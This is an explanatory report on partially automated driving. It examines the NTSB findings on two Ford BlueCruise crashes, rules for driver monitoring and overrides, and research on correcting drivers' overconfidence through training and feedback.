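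The statement also calls alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". Only one of the two Ford drivers is known to have been drinking. Police in San Antonio examined the other at the roadside and found no signs of intoxication. The drunk driver in that crash was in the car the Ford hit. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford noted the driver of its vehicle was impaired in one of the two crashes, which is accurate.

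Ford told Noble that newer versions of BlueCruise do not work unless automatic emergency braking is on. This closes one gap the NTSB identified, but it would not have prevented either crash, because the braking system was on in both cars and did not react.

### Overreliance is not overconfidence in skill

The NTSB found that both drivers relied too much on the car, but it made no finding about how either of them rated their own driving. Its closest comment is a general remark, from an earlier investigation, that impaired drivers often cannot make sound decisions about their ability to drive safely. The San Antonio driver's claim that he was paying attention is about his behavior that evening, not his driving skill. Neither crash is therefore evidence that drivers overrate their skill.

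Even the finding of overreliance is inferred from behaviour, because the NTSB did not interview either driver. The inference is fairly strong in San Antonio, where the driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and went back to the screen after two warnings. It is weaker in Philadelphia, because a drunk person might also use a phone while driving an ordinary car.

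Some people may turn to automation because they doubt their own driving. Funk reported that board members at the hearing on the two crashes worried that drivers who have taken alcohol or drugs believe the system can help them drive. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, said it was obvious that people were buying the technology to drive home drunk. Such drivers may judge their own driving that night realistically but greatly overestimate the car.

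Past records would not have identified these two drivers either. The San Antonio driver had no earlier crashes or moving violations on his Texas record, and the Philadelphia driver had no earlier moving violations. A carmaker that monitored attention only in drivers with bad records would not have monitored either of them.

### Eyes on the road are not enough

A better camera would have detected the phone in the Philadelphia crash and the driver's repeated glances away from the road in the San Antonio crash, but some drivers hit an obstacle even while looking straight at it.

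In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues in Sweden had 76 drivers supervise a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the car's path, and the automation did not react. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

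The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. The car's reminders to watch the road kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But after half an hour in which the car had dealt with everything, some drivers expected it to deal with the object too. They saw the object but did not realise that they had to act.

A later analysis of the same 76 drivers, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), found that only people who reported high trust in the automation to avoid the object had crashed. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. Before the hearing on the Ford crashes, Newsday quoted the engineering professor Missy Cummings making a common objection to hands-free systems, that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds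 off driving as well. She may be right, but the Swedish results suggest that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel does not make them attentive.

When the car issued a takeover request before the same event, nobody crashed. The request made it clear that the driver had to deal with the obstacle. But the groups in such experiments are small, and if 30 drivers all avoid an obstacle, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 10%. The 28% crash rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 39%, and results from a test track may not carry over to public roads. The difference is still large enough to matter to a designer.

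A car can request a takeover only for a problem it has detected. The Philadelphia car detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, too late for a request to help. Under partial automation, a request is often most needed when the car has not detected that anything is wrong.

Designers can also keep the driver involved in steering. According to the NTSB, systems that let the driver and the automation steer together hold the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged, partly because they can feel that the car isn't perfect. This works only if their hands are on the wheel. Drivers who follow a hands-on rule in these systems help steer, whereas those in the Swedish experiments only held the wheel.

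Better emergency braking also helps, whatever the driver is doing. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Above that speed, the brakes must engage, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that if a car going 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In a study the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. A designer could also limit the automation to speeds at which the car can stop for what it detects. The hands-on mode of BlueCruise in the 2022 cars worked at up to 113 mph.

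### Rules and ratings

The strictest detailed criteria that the NTSB compares with Ford's design come from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for buyers. Carmakers have to meet them only if they want the top safety rating.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
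| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The phone rule addresses what probably happened in Philadelphia. It is less certain that the other rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. Under the three-second limit, each of the driver's two warnings would have come at least two seconds earlier, but none of his later looks at the screen lasted three seconds. The effect of the rule on repeated looks depends on what he did after the second warning. If he watched the road for two full seconds, the count would have restarted and reached only four seconds by the time he hit the Honda. If he only glanced up, the count would have included the long look before the warning and could have reached ten seconds just before the crash, which would have been too late to help much.

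A determined driver could get round these criteria too. Three 2.9-second looks away, separated by brief glances at the road and followed by two seconds watching it, stay within both limits. A driver who kept repeating this pattern would be looking away 78% of the time. That is still better than the 96% possible in the 2022 Mach-E, and the driver would get a proper look at the road every 11 seconds.

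The IIHS began rating partial automation in 2024. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. The IIHS also gives credit to systems that lock out a driver who fails to respond. Both the IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems. An approval authority shouldn't take such a rating as proof that the monitoring is good enough, because it only shows how a system compares with others.

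Euro NCAP also tests whether adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, at speeds up to 130 km/h. Neither the IIHS nor the US government's rating programme tests adaptive cruise control. Buyers can't tell from a rating that covers only driver monitoring how much the driver will need to correct the system.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers partial automation, under the name "driver control assistance systems", in countries that have adopted it. The car must detect when the driver is disengaged, escalate its warnings and stop if the driver still does not respond. It must also be able to bar a persistently inattentive driver from using the system again on that trip. The European Union separately requires new cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on. This rule has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

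The United States has no equivalent. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop monitoring standards together. According to NHTSA, SAE International showed little interest. NHTSA continued research alone and presented some early results in November 2025. In March 2026, the NTSB replaced that request with its recommendation that NHTSA require monitoring that minimises misuse.

NHTSA is not obliged to follow the recommendation, but it can act against Ford directly. It was still investigating the two crashes when Noble reported on the recommendations. The regulator has missed a legal deadline of November 2024 for requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. It planned to finish analysing public comments on that rule by November 2026 and had set no date for issuing it.

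## Deciding when the driver may override the car

The Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia did nothing before they crashed. A driver can also cause a crash by intervening when the automation is handling the situation. Designers therefore have to decide when the driver's steering, braking or accelerating should override the automation.

### How an override works

During automated driving, the driver and the software can both send commands to the wheels and brakes, so the car needs a rule for which commands to follow.

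The driver usually takes over steering by turning the wheel with more than a set force, which a sensor measures. Below that threshold, the car treats the input as a resting hand and keeps steering itself. If the threshold is too low, a driver reaching for a bottle can switch the automation off without noticing. If it is too high, a driver trying to avoid a cyclist has to fight the wheel and may swerve when it suddenly gives way.

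In most cars with partial automation, pressing the brake cancels the automatic speed control, while pressing the accelerator only suspends it. The car speeds up and often keeps steering itself while the driver presses the accelerator, then returns to its set speed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for partial automation, defines an override as a temporary intervention. A driver can therefore override the system without switching it off, and may not realise that the car has stopped slowing down for traffic.

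Under conditional automation the driver may be watching a film, so accidental contact from a knee or elbow is a bigger concern. In UN Regulation No. 157, UNECE (the UN's Economic Commission for Europe) requires steering input to pass a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the car. The threshold varies with signs that the driver is attentive, such as looking at the road. A driver who presses a pedal while holding the wheel switches the automation off. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, pressing a pedal firmly enough triggers a takeover request instead.

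The same regulation is stricter about accelerating than about braking. If the driver brakes harder than the car, the driver's braking must normally take effect. The driver's acceleration may take effect only if the car still meets the regulation's other requirements, which include avoiding foreseeable collisions. The car may also weaken or ignore any driver input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

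### Why the driver usually wins

Under partial automation, it would be hard to hold drivers responsible for a car they could not override. UN Regulation No. 171 requires a safe way to override the system or switch it off at any time. A 2014 change to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, allowed conditionally automated cars provided that drivers can always override them, according to *Analysis and assistance of driver actions in dynamic and critical driving situations*, a project description from DFG, Germany's main research funder.

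The automation also makes mistakes that only the driver can correct, so the driver needs a brake pedal that works immediately. Condon (2026) reports in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* that the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which Tesla's system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The regulator is also looking into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology.

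Allowing drivers to override the car does not ensure that they can do it well. TU Dresden (2022) and the vehicle-inspection company DEKRA found that people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely when automation malfunctioned.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial automation system.

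According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicate that the driver overrode the system before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where traffic must turn right, but the car went straight on. It was daylight and the road was dry.

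According to an arrest affidavit described in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), the driver told police that he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". The affidavit also states that he did not use the brake pedal in the last minute, denied having felt ill, and had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system.

The data show how far down the pedal was, but not why. A driver might press it on purpose, mistake it for the brake or slump onto it while unconscious. In its July report, the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* overstates the report by summarising it as finding that the driver caused the crash.

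The Next Web also reports that investigators found searches on his phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Those would be complaints about how the car drives, and they don't show how he rated his own driving or why the pedal was down that evening. The crash is therefore not evidence of overconfidence in skill.

### Braking and swerving more than necessary

Drivers can also do harm by braking or changing lanes when the car already has the situation under control. *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control* (2020) tested this in a simulator with 42 undistracted drivers. Each faced nine critical situations in which a vehicle in front braked. The researchers varied the gap between the vehicles and how violently the car had to move.

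The drivers took over very quickly. They also judged the danger fairly well, braking harder and changing lanes more often in more critical situations. But they braked much harder than the automation did and changed lanes when they didn't need to. This raised the risk of losing control, being hit from behind and colliding with an overtaking vehicle.

Hard braking can endanger the car behind. In an invented example, two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart. The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², the one behind can stop easily. If the driver in front takes over and brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind needs about 97 metres to stop but has only 90, so it hits the car in front at about 35 km/h.

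*What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control* (Roche, Becker and Thüring, 2022) reports a companion experiment on swerving. Sixty drivers went through eight manoeuvres in which the car changed lanes to avoid an obstacle and then changed back. A sound prompted them to take over partway through. They again reacted quickly, but steered and braked more than necessary, which made them more likely to leave the lane or crash.

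These drivers heard a sound when it was time to act, so the experiment can't show how often people would take over on their own. Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022) left that decision to the driver in two simulator studies with 100 people in total, reported in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*. Drivers were more likely to intervene when they were close to the vehicle ahead and when they trusted the automation less. The researchers had influenced that trust beforehand by varying how reliable the automation was. The interventions therefore reflect drivers' opinion of the car, and a nervous driver who distrusts it may brake as hard as a confident one.

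The researchers could call such an intervention unnecessary because they knew that the simulated car would brake enough. A driver on a real road doesn't know whether the car will, and in San Antonio the car would not have braked at all. A clear signal that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and is braking for it might prevent some of these takeovers.

### Drivers who think they are better than the car

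People who think they drive better than the automation have another reason to intervene early or switch it off. Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, studied this belief in a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans. Half chose a level of automation for themselves, from Level 0 to Level 5, and the other half chose a level for other people. The first group chose Level 2 on average and the second chose Level 3, according to *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the research. About 77% rated themselves better drivers than automated vehicles.

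A second experiment asked 803 people about riding in fully automated cars. On average, they rated this 40 out of 100 for themselves and 52 for others. The difference came from how highly they rated themselves as drivers, not from different opinions of what the cars could do. Agarwal, De Freitas and Morewedge (2024) add in Harvard Business Review that people consider automated cars safe and trustworthy but still think they themselves drive better.

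This belief could be true of everyone, unlike the claim to be better than most other drivers. All 77% would be right if the automated car drove badly enough. Whether a given driver is wrong depends on the car, the road and the weather, and the survey did not measure how well anyone drove.

The study also included no observations of drivers overriding a car. Drivers who feel superior to the automation may plausibly interfere with it more, but they might also supervise it more carefully. To find out, researchers would have to record how people rate themselves and the car, then count how many of their overrides helped and how many did harm. The average preference for Level 2 suggests that many people who think they drive better than the automation will still choose cars they have to supervise.

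### What each design does when the driver is right

Any restriction on overrides will sometimes block a driver who is right. Two hypothetical situations help to compare the possible designs. In the first, the car has failed to detect a stopped vehicle, and the driver brakes. In the second, the car has misclassified the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle and stopped on a motorway. A lorry is 100 metres behind, travelling at 80 km/h, and its driver isn't looking. The car's driver sees the lorry in the mirror and presses the accelerator.

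A car that always obeys the driver handles both situations well. It brakes at once for the stopped vehicle. On the motorway it accelerates at, say, 3 m/s², so the lorry comes within about 18 metres but never reaches it. But the car also obeys a driver who has pressed the wrong pedal.

Asking for confirmation filters out many such mistakes. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System* describes emergency braking systems that make the driver move from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car will drive on. Few people would do that by accident. But if confirming takes the motorway driver an extra 1.5 seconds, the lorry hits the car with a speed difference of about 35 km/h. Confirmation suits braking even less, because a car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second. It works best when nothing is urgent. UN Regulation No. 157 suggests safeguards such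 as a double press of the button for switching conditional automation off.

A car could instead limit inputs that seem implausible, such as full acceleration towards the end of a residential street. Suppose a driver at 30 mph floors the accelerator and the car gains speed at 4 m/s². After 100 metres it is doing 70 mph. If the software limits acceleration to 1.5 m/s², the car reaches 49 mph over the same distance, with about half the kinetic energy. That is a large improvement, but hitting a house at 49 mph is still very dangerous. To prevent the crash, the car would have to brake against the driver's command.

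When the driver is right, limiting acceleration can be worse than asking for confirmation. If the car on the motorway pulls away at only 1.5 m/s², the lorry hits it with a speed difference of about 50 km/h. The limit might apply in this case because the car still detects an obstacle ahead, and the error that made it stop also makes the driver's correct response look like a mistake. A limit should therefore depend on separate evidence, such as a second type of sensor or a map showing that the road ends. The car should also check for traffic behind before applying the limit.

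The remaining option is to let the driver override the automation while emergency braking stays active. The UN regulations partly require this. Cars with partial automation must have emergency braking, and the automation must not suppress it. In cars with conditional automation, emergency braking must stay active when the driver switches the automation off. Emergency braking doesn't interfere with a driver who brakes for a stopped vehicle, because the car either does nothing or brakes as well.

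On the motorway, however, emergency braking could hold the car in front of the lorry. UN Regulation No. 157 lets the automated system delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the imminent risk of collision has gone. If the risk was never real, the driver has to wait for the software to correct itself. Some designs avoid this by cancelling emergency braking when the driver floors the accelerator, but the braking then offers no protection to someone who floors it by mistake.

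No single rule suits all three controls. The brake should normally take effect immediately and in full, even though some drivers will brake too hard. The DFG project proposed an assistant that compensates for overreactions, but reducing the driver's braking is risky if the driver has seen something the car has missed. At 100 km/h, braking at 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² adds about 16 metres to the stopping distance. For steering, the car could resist a swerve into a vehicle it has detected alongside, without making the swerve impossible.

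The accelerator is the best candidate for a limit on overrides, because a mistaken press adds speed. Emergency braking should also stay on while the driver presses the accelerator. A driver who is sure that the car is wrong still needs a way to override it, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again. That takes some time, so the car should not require it when its sensors give conflicting readings or a vehicle is approaching fast from behind.

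Drivers probably press the accelerator fully by mistake far less often than they do so deliberately, so even an accurate limit would mostly affect drivers who meant to accelerate. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 full presses are mistakes. A limit that catches 90% of them and wrongly restricts 0.1% of the rest would stop 9 mistakes and hold back about 100 drivers who meant to accelerate. This may be worthwhile if most of those 100 are only overtaking a tractor more slowly, but not if several are trying to get out of the way of a lorry. An approval authority should ask the carmaker to count both the mistakes the limit misses and the deliberate presses it restricts, and to report what happened to the drivers it held back.

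## Correcting drivers' views of their own skill

Attention checks, longer time budgets for takeover and limits on the accelerator protect drivers however skilled they think they are. A carmaker could also try to correct drivers' views of their own skill, for example by teaching an owner who expects to take over in one second that he needs three. Driving instructors have tried to correct such beliefs for decades, and some of their courses made things worse.

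### Why experience corrects so little

Driving gets safer with practice. Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010), in *How can we produce safer new drivers?*, describe a survey of 911 American high-school students who reported 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles. The rate fell to about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000 miles. But even at the higher rate, a new driver has about a 92% chance of covering the first 250 miles without a crash, so most beginners don't find out how dangerous those miles were.

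Later mistakes seldom have consequences either, because roads and traffic leave room for error, as Dogan (2013) explains in the doctoral thesis *Driving feedback*. A driver can read his phone at the wheel thousands of times without crashing, and may well conclude that he is good at it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When It Comes To Driving*, Roy and Liersch think some drivers consider themselves superior partly because they can text at the wheel.

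Dogan, drawing on Kruger and Dunning, gives four reasons why people keep a wrong view of their skill: they get no feedback, they blame a failure on something else, they don't understand why they failed, or nobody tells them how to improve. All four apply to driving. Drivers may not notice their near misses, for example, and if they do crash, they can blame the rain or the other driver. Driving lessons don't solve this problem, because learners almost never experience a crash, as Horswill, Hill and colleagues point out in *An online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking, speeding, and over-revving*.

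General safety messages are easy to dismiss. *A study on the accuracy of self-assessed driving skill* (Nakai, 2011) cites research in which safety campaigns had little effect on highly confident drivers. A driver can believe a poster warning that many people overrate their driving and still think he is one of the good ones. People also tend to believe that others are more prone to biased judgement than they are themselves.

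Drivers of automated cars get even less evidence of their own skill, because whenever the car handles a hazard, they can imagine that they would have handled it too.

A remedy can change what drivers believe, how they drive or how often they crash, but improving one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others. A driver may admit that he reacts slowly and still tailgate. Another may drive more gently because his employer is monitoring him, without changing his opinion of his skill.

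### Skid training

One remedy for overconfidence is to make drivers as skilled as they think they are. Several Nordic countries tried this by requiring courses in driving on slippery roads.

*Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured the effects of two courses in the second phase of Norwegian driver training. The course on slippery roads increased crash risk for a couple of years, while the course on driving in the dark reduced it, so extra training alone does not explain the increase. Both effects appeared only among men.

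Christensen and Glad (1996) later studied a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles, analysing the data in three ways. All three analyses pointed to more crashes among drivers who had taken the course, but only one of the increases was statistically significant. They concluded that the course may have raised the risk and certainly did not reduce it.

The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) describes a pooled analysis of six studies on emergency-skills courses. Crash rates rose in every case, by 12% for car drivers and by 45% for ambulance drivers.

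In Finland, skid training became compulsory for new drivers in 1990. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 41,000 novices, half of whom had got their licences the year before the change, and about three-quarters replied. The training had no effect on slippery-road crashes. A second survey, of 1,300 drivers, found that those who had taken the course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads.

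The usual explanation is that drivers lose the skills they learned in a skid course but remain confident in them. Few people skid often enough to stay in practice, but they remember taking the course. A trained driver might therefore set off on a snowy night when an untrained one would stay at home. SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?* adds that courses on preventing skids do not seem to be harmful, though people who take them also seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads.

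Crash records can't show whether confidence caused the extra crashes, but Gregersen tested part of the explanation in a 1996 experiment. He randomly divided 53 learner drivers in Stockholm into two groups and gave each group 30 minutes of training. One group practised braking and steering around an obstacle on a simulated slippery surface, to become as good at it as possible. The other group's training aimed to show learners that their skill in this manoeuvre was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the first group rated its ability higher than the second group did, but the two groups performed equally well.

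Gregersen did not compare these groups with an untrained one, so it is unclear whether the practice raised confidence in one group or the other lesson lowered it in the other. The Finnish survey suggests that practice does raise confidence.

The Nordic courses were mostly compulsory, so they also reached drivers who would never have volunteered. In a later Norwegian project, Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tested a skid course with different versions for different types of driver, sorting 169 driving-school students into sensation seekers, risky drivers, responsible drivers and safety seekers. The course had no significant effect on confidence, attitudes, behaviour or crashes. However, the sample was far too small to show whether the course reduced crashes. If 10% of untrained drivers crashed in a year and the course halved that rate, there would be only about 8 crashes in an untrained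 half of the group and 4 in a trained half.

According to *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (De Winter and Kovácsová, 2016), electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has made skid training less relevant. But takeovers, like skids, are rare and urgent, and a carmaker could easily offer half an hour of practice that owners would still remember after they had lost the skill.

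### Showing drivers their limits

An instructor can let drivers feel how easily a car slides and how little they can do about it, instead of teaching them to control a skid. European researchers recommended combining such a session with a drive in traffic, a self-assessment and a group discussion. Finland and Austria made such courses compulsory. According to the International Road Federation, self-reported crashes seem to have fallen in Austria but not by much in Finland.

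A voluntary Dutch driving course had no overall effect on self-assessment, attitudes or willingness to take risks, but results differed between its two sites. Drivers became more cautious at one and took more risks at the other, where the instructors didn't believe in the approach and would rather have taught skid recovery. The instructors may have caused the difference, although two sites are too few to be sure. Drivers who practise skidding on a track may remember that they regained control, whatever the instructor wanted them to learn.

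The federation's summary overstates the evidence. It opens with the claim that training in risk awareness and self-awareness can reduce young drivers' crash rates, but ends with the conclusion that there is "no clear evidence" of such a reduction.

Another approach is to tell drivers that somebody will check their self-ratings. *Optimism Bias* cites research in which people rated their driving skill and safety lower when they expected an objective assessment. But Dogan cites a study in which young drivers still overrated themselves even when they knew they would be tested in a simulator. Where the ratings do fall, drivers may just be giving more modest answers to avoid embarrassment. Researchers could check this by asking them again later, when they expect no test.

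Practice at self-assessment may help too. In Finland, candidates have rated themselves as part of the driving test since 2000. Nakai cites surveys in which about half of the Finnish and Dutch candidates judged their driving realistically, while 58% to 70% of Swedish candidates overestimated it. But self-assessment was still new in the Netherlands and Sweden, so it can't explain why Dutch candidates rated themselves more realistically than Swedish ones. The countries also differed in how much practice learners got and how many passed the test.

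### Scores, graphs and video

In a hazard-perception test, drivers watch film of real traffic and press a button when they see a danger developing. Each driver gets their own score, which is higher for pressing early.

Dogan tested whether a score alone would correct people's expectations. Thirty-six students in Groningen took three versions of the test, each with 12 hazards worth up to five points each, and predicted their score out of 60 before each version. Half of them then saw their actual scores, for each clip and in total, and all of these students did worse than they had predicted.

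The students who saw their scores kept overestimating themselves in all three versions, and their scores did not improve. Instead, they doubted the test, rating how well the score reflected their true performance between 2.2 and 2.4 out of 7 on average. They were also less satisfied with their performance than the students who saw no scores.

Their doubts are understandable, because participants typically noticed about 9 of the 12 hazards and many probably felt that they were doing well. They lost most of their points by reacting late. A participant who got three points for each of nine hazards would score only 27 out of 60. The scores for each clip show participants where they lost points, but not why they were slow or how to do better.

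In another experiment, drivers got much more informative feedback. Some saw a graph comparing their response times with those of an average driver and an expert, some saw the comparison on video, and some saw both. All three groups became better at spotting hazards and rated their skill lower than drivers who got no feedback. On average, they no longer overrated themselves. Seeing both the video and the graph improved performance most.

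The two experiments used different tests, and Dogan's groups were small, so the type of feedback may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, a low score for a clip can show a driver only that he was slow, while watching an expert react to a pedestrian two seconds before he does can also show him what he missed.

Training in hazard perception can also change how people drive. Horswill and colleagues tested a six-week online course with more than a hundred clips of real crashes and found less heavy braking, speeding and over-revving in everyday driving. In a randomised trial of a course meant to slow forgetting, trained novices still did better on a hazard test about ten weeks later. The International Road Federation also cites experiments in which hazard training made drivers take fewer risks, whereas training in car handling made them take more.

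Hazard training has better evidence of reducing crashes than the other remedies do. Helman and colleagues conclude that most driver education has little or no direct effect on new drivers' crash risk, but that hazard perception is the exception. After Great Britain introduced it, new drivers had substantially fewer crashes of some types. They may have crashed less because they spotted hazards sooner, without becoming any more modest about their skill.

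Self-ratings can also fall on average even if some drivers don't change their minds. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to follow the drivers who overrated themselves most and compare them with equally overconfident drivers who got no feedback. Without that comparison, regression to the mean would make the most overconfident drivers seem to become less overconfident even if the feedback did nothing.

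### Recorders in the car

A recorder can log speed, braking and acceleration on every trip, so drivers can less easily dismiss its results as the product of an artificial test. Dogan cites studies in which feedback in the car led drivers to keep to speed limits, wear seat belts and leave more space behind the car ahead.

The improvement from feedback often fades after a few months. Feedback has worked best when combined with money, such as a bonus for safe driving, and has not produced lasting change by itself. One likely reason is that much risky driving is deliberate, and drivers who speed on purpose learn nothing new from a report that they were speeding. They may slow down for the bonus, but that doesn't show that they now rate their skill lower.

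Drivers who agree to have a recorder in their cars may also be unusually willing to learn. All 327 company-car drivers in a field study of eco-driving, for example, had agreed to have a device installed. Automated cars could reach more people because many already have cameras and sensors that record what the driver does.

The Ford driver in San Antonio said that he was definitely paying attention, but the camera had recorded him looking mostly at the screen. A report after each trip showing how long he had looked away might have corrected his view of his attention months earlier, though not his view of his skill.

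### Training people to take over

Training for automated cars may soon become routine. In 2025, after several fatal crashes, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems, according to *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes research in which drivers took over sooner after learning about their responsibilities than after learning only about the system's limits.

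Wang and colleagues divided 48 novice drivers into three groups of 16. All had held a licence for less than a year and had never used driver-assistance features. One group got only basic instructions. The second also learned about the system's limits, past crashes, distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third got all of that and then practised four takeovers, with immediate feedback on how quickly and accurately they had responded.

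Straight after the training, everybody drove a simulator with conditional automation on a road with a 120 km/h limit. Four times, while they were doing mental arithmetic or a memory task, the car asked them to take over because of roadworks or fog. They had 6 or 10 seconds. These are the differences from the group with basic instructions:

| | Knowledge and responsibility | The same, plus practice |
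|---|---|---|
| Time to switch off the automation | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter |
| Share of time spent looking at the other task before the request | 14.6 points lower | 22.8 points lower |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No reliable difference | 11 cm smaller |
| Workload, on a 20-point scale | No reliable difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Trust in the automation | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

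Saving 0.85 seconds at 120 km/h gives the driver another 28 metres. Practice didn't make people any faster than the lesson alone, but it seems to have helped them steer more steadily and find the takeovers less demanding.

Trained drivers probably responded faster partly because they watched the road more before the request. They spent less time looking at the other task, although conditional automation allows drivers to look away. An owner watching a film three months later may not keep glancing up, and would then lose some of the 0.85-second improvement. The test came immediately after the training, so it can't show how long any of the benefits last.

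Wang and colleagues suggest that the lower workload indicates greater confidence in handling takeovers, but they didn't measure self-rated skill or ask drivers to predict how well they would take over. If they are right, researchers should check whether confidence rose faster than skill.

### A feedback procedure to test

A designer could combine the more successful parts of these remedies in an experiment, using a dealership simulator or a closed track. Before the first takeover, drivers would predict how many seconds they will need to begin steering or braking deliberately, and whether they will avoid the obstacle. An estimate in seconds is less open to personal interpretation than a phrase like "good driver". Drivers would also rate their general driving skill and their trust in the car separately.

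The driver would then watch a film until the car issued a takeover request. Because a single reaction time is unreliable, he should do about three takeovers in different situations, with the first reported separately. The researchers should also record whether he checked the next lane and how hard he braked, because rewarding speed alone would teach people to grab the wheel before they understood the situation.

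Next, the driver would see his prediction beside the result, in seconds and in metres. If he predicted 1.5 seconds and took 3.2, a car at 120 km/h would have travelled 57 metres further than he expected. A video would show his takeover beside an average driver's and an expert's, and mark what he looked at too late. *Driving simulator-based training to improve self-rating ability of driving performance*, a pilot study with 21 older drivers, compared feedback on errors alone with feedback that also covered what people did right. Telling drivers what they did right as well as what they did wrong might make them less likely to dismiss the result.

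Three months later, the driver would make new predictions and do new takeovers. These invented results show why the researchers need to measure both:

| | First prediction | First result | Later prediction | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Ben | 1.5 s | 3.2 s | 1.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Carl | 1.5 s | 3.2 s | 1.0 s | 2.6 s |

Anna has learned how long she needs to take over. Ben has forgotten the lesson or never accepted it. Carl takes over faster than before, but he expects to be even faster than he is, so his prediction is almost as inaccurate as it was at the start. If a trial measured only takeover time, he would appear to be its greatest success.

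The researchers would randomly assign half of the drivers to a comparison group that does the same takeovers without seeing any results. They should decide what counts as failure before they start. One reasonable rule is that the procedure fails if, after three months, the feedback group's predictions are not at least half a second closer to their results than the comparison group's are to theirs. It also fails if the quarter of drivers whose predictions were least accurate at the start do not show this improvement, even if everybody else does. Drivers who refuse to come back should count as uncorrected, because those who overrated themselves most may be the most offended by their results.

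The procedure could also do harm. Drivers might leave more confident but no more skilled, as happened with the skid courses. They might also learn that they are slow and respond by relying too much on the car and watching the road less. The researchers should therefore also record where drivers look while the automation is on.

A proper test needs far more than 48 people. If prediction errors typically vary by 1.2 seconds, an experiment needs about 92 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-second improvement. Each group needs about 370 drivers to detect the same improvement among the quarter with the widest gap, or 460 if a fifth of them don't return.

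Even that experiment couldn't show whether the feedback prevents crashes. If one car in 1,000 crashed during a takeover each year and feedback halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 cars in each group for a year. A large carmaker could do this by offering the procedure to some randomly chosen buyers before offering it to the rest. It should compare everyone who got the early offer with everyone who didn't, because the buyers who accept are probably more careful to begin with.

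## Deciding who may supervise an automated car

Feedback won't correct every driver, and some people drive badly even when they know they do. A carmaker or regulator could therefore bar certain people from using the automation. It could let everyone with a driving licence use it, require an extra test, exclude people with bad driving records, or let everyone use it and suspend those who misuse it.

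### Admitting everyone with a licence

Under partial automation, the person supervising the car is legally its driver, so an ordinary licence is enough. Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that Tesla has renamed its supervised system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which could help it win approval in the EU and the UK. The new name describes the owner's role more accurately than "Full Self-Driving" did, but it doesn't change who may supervise the car.

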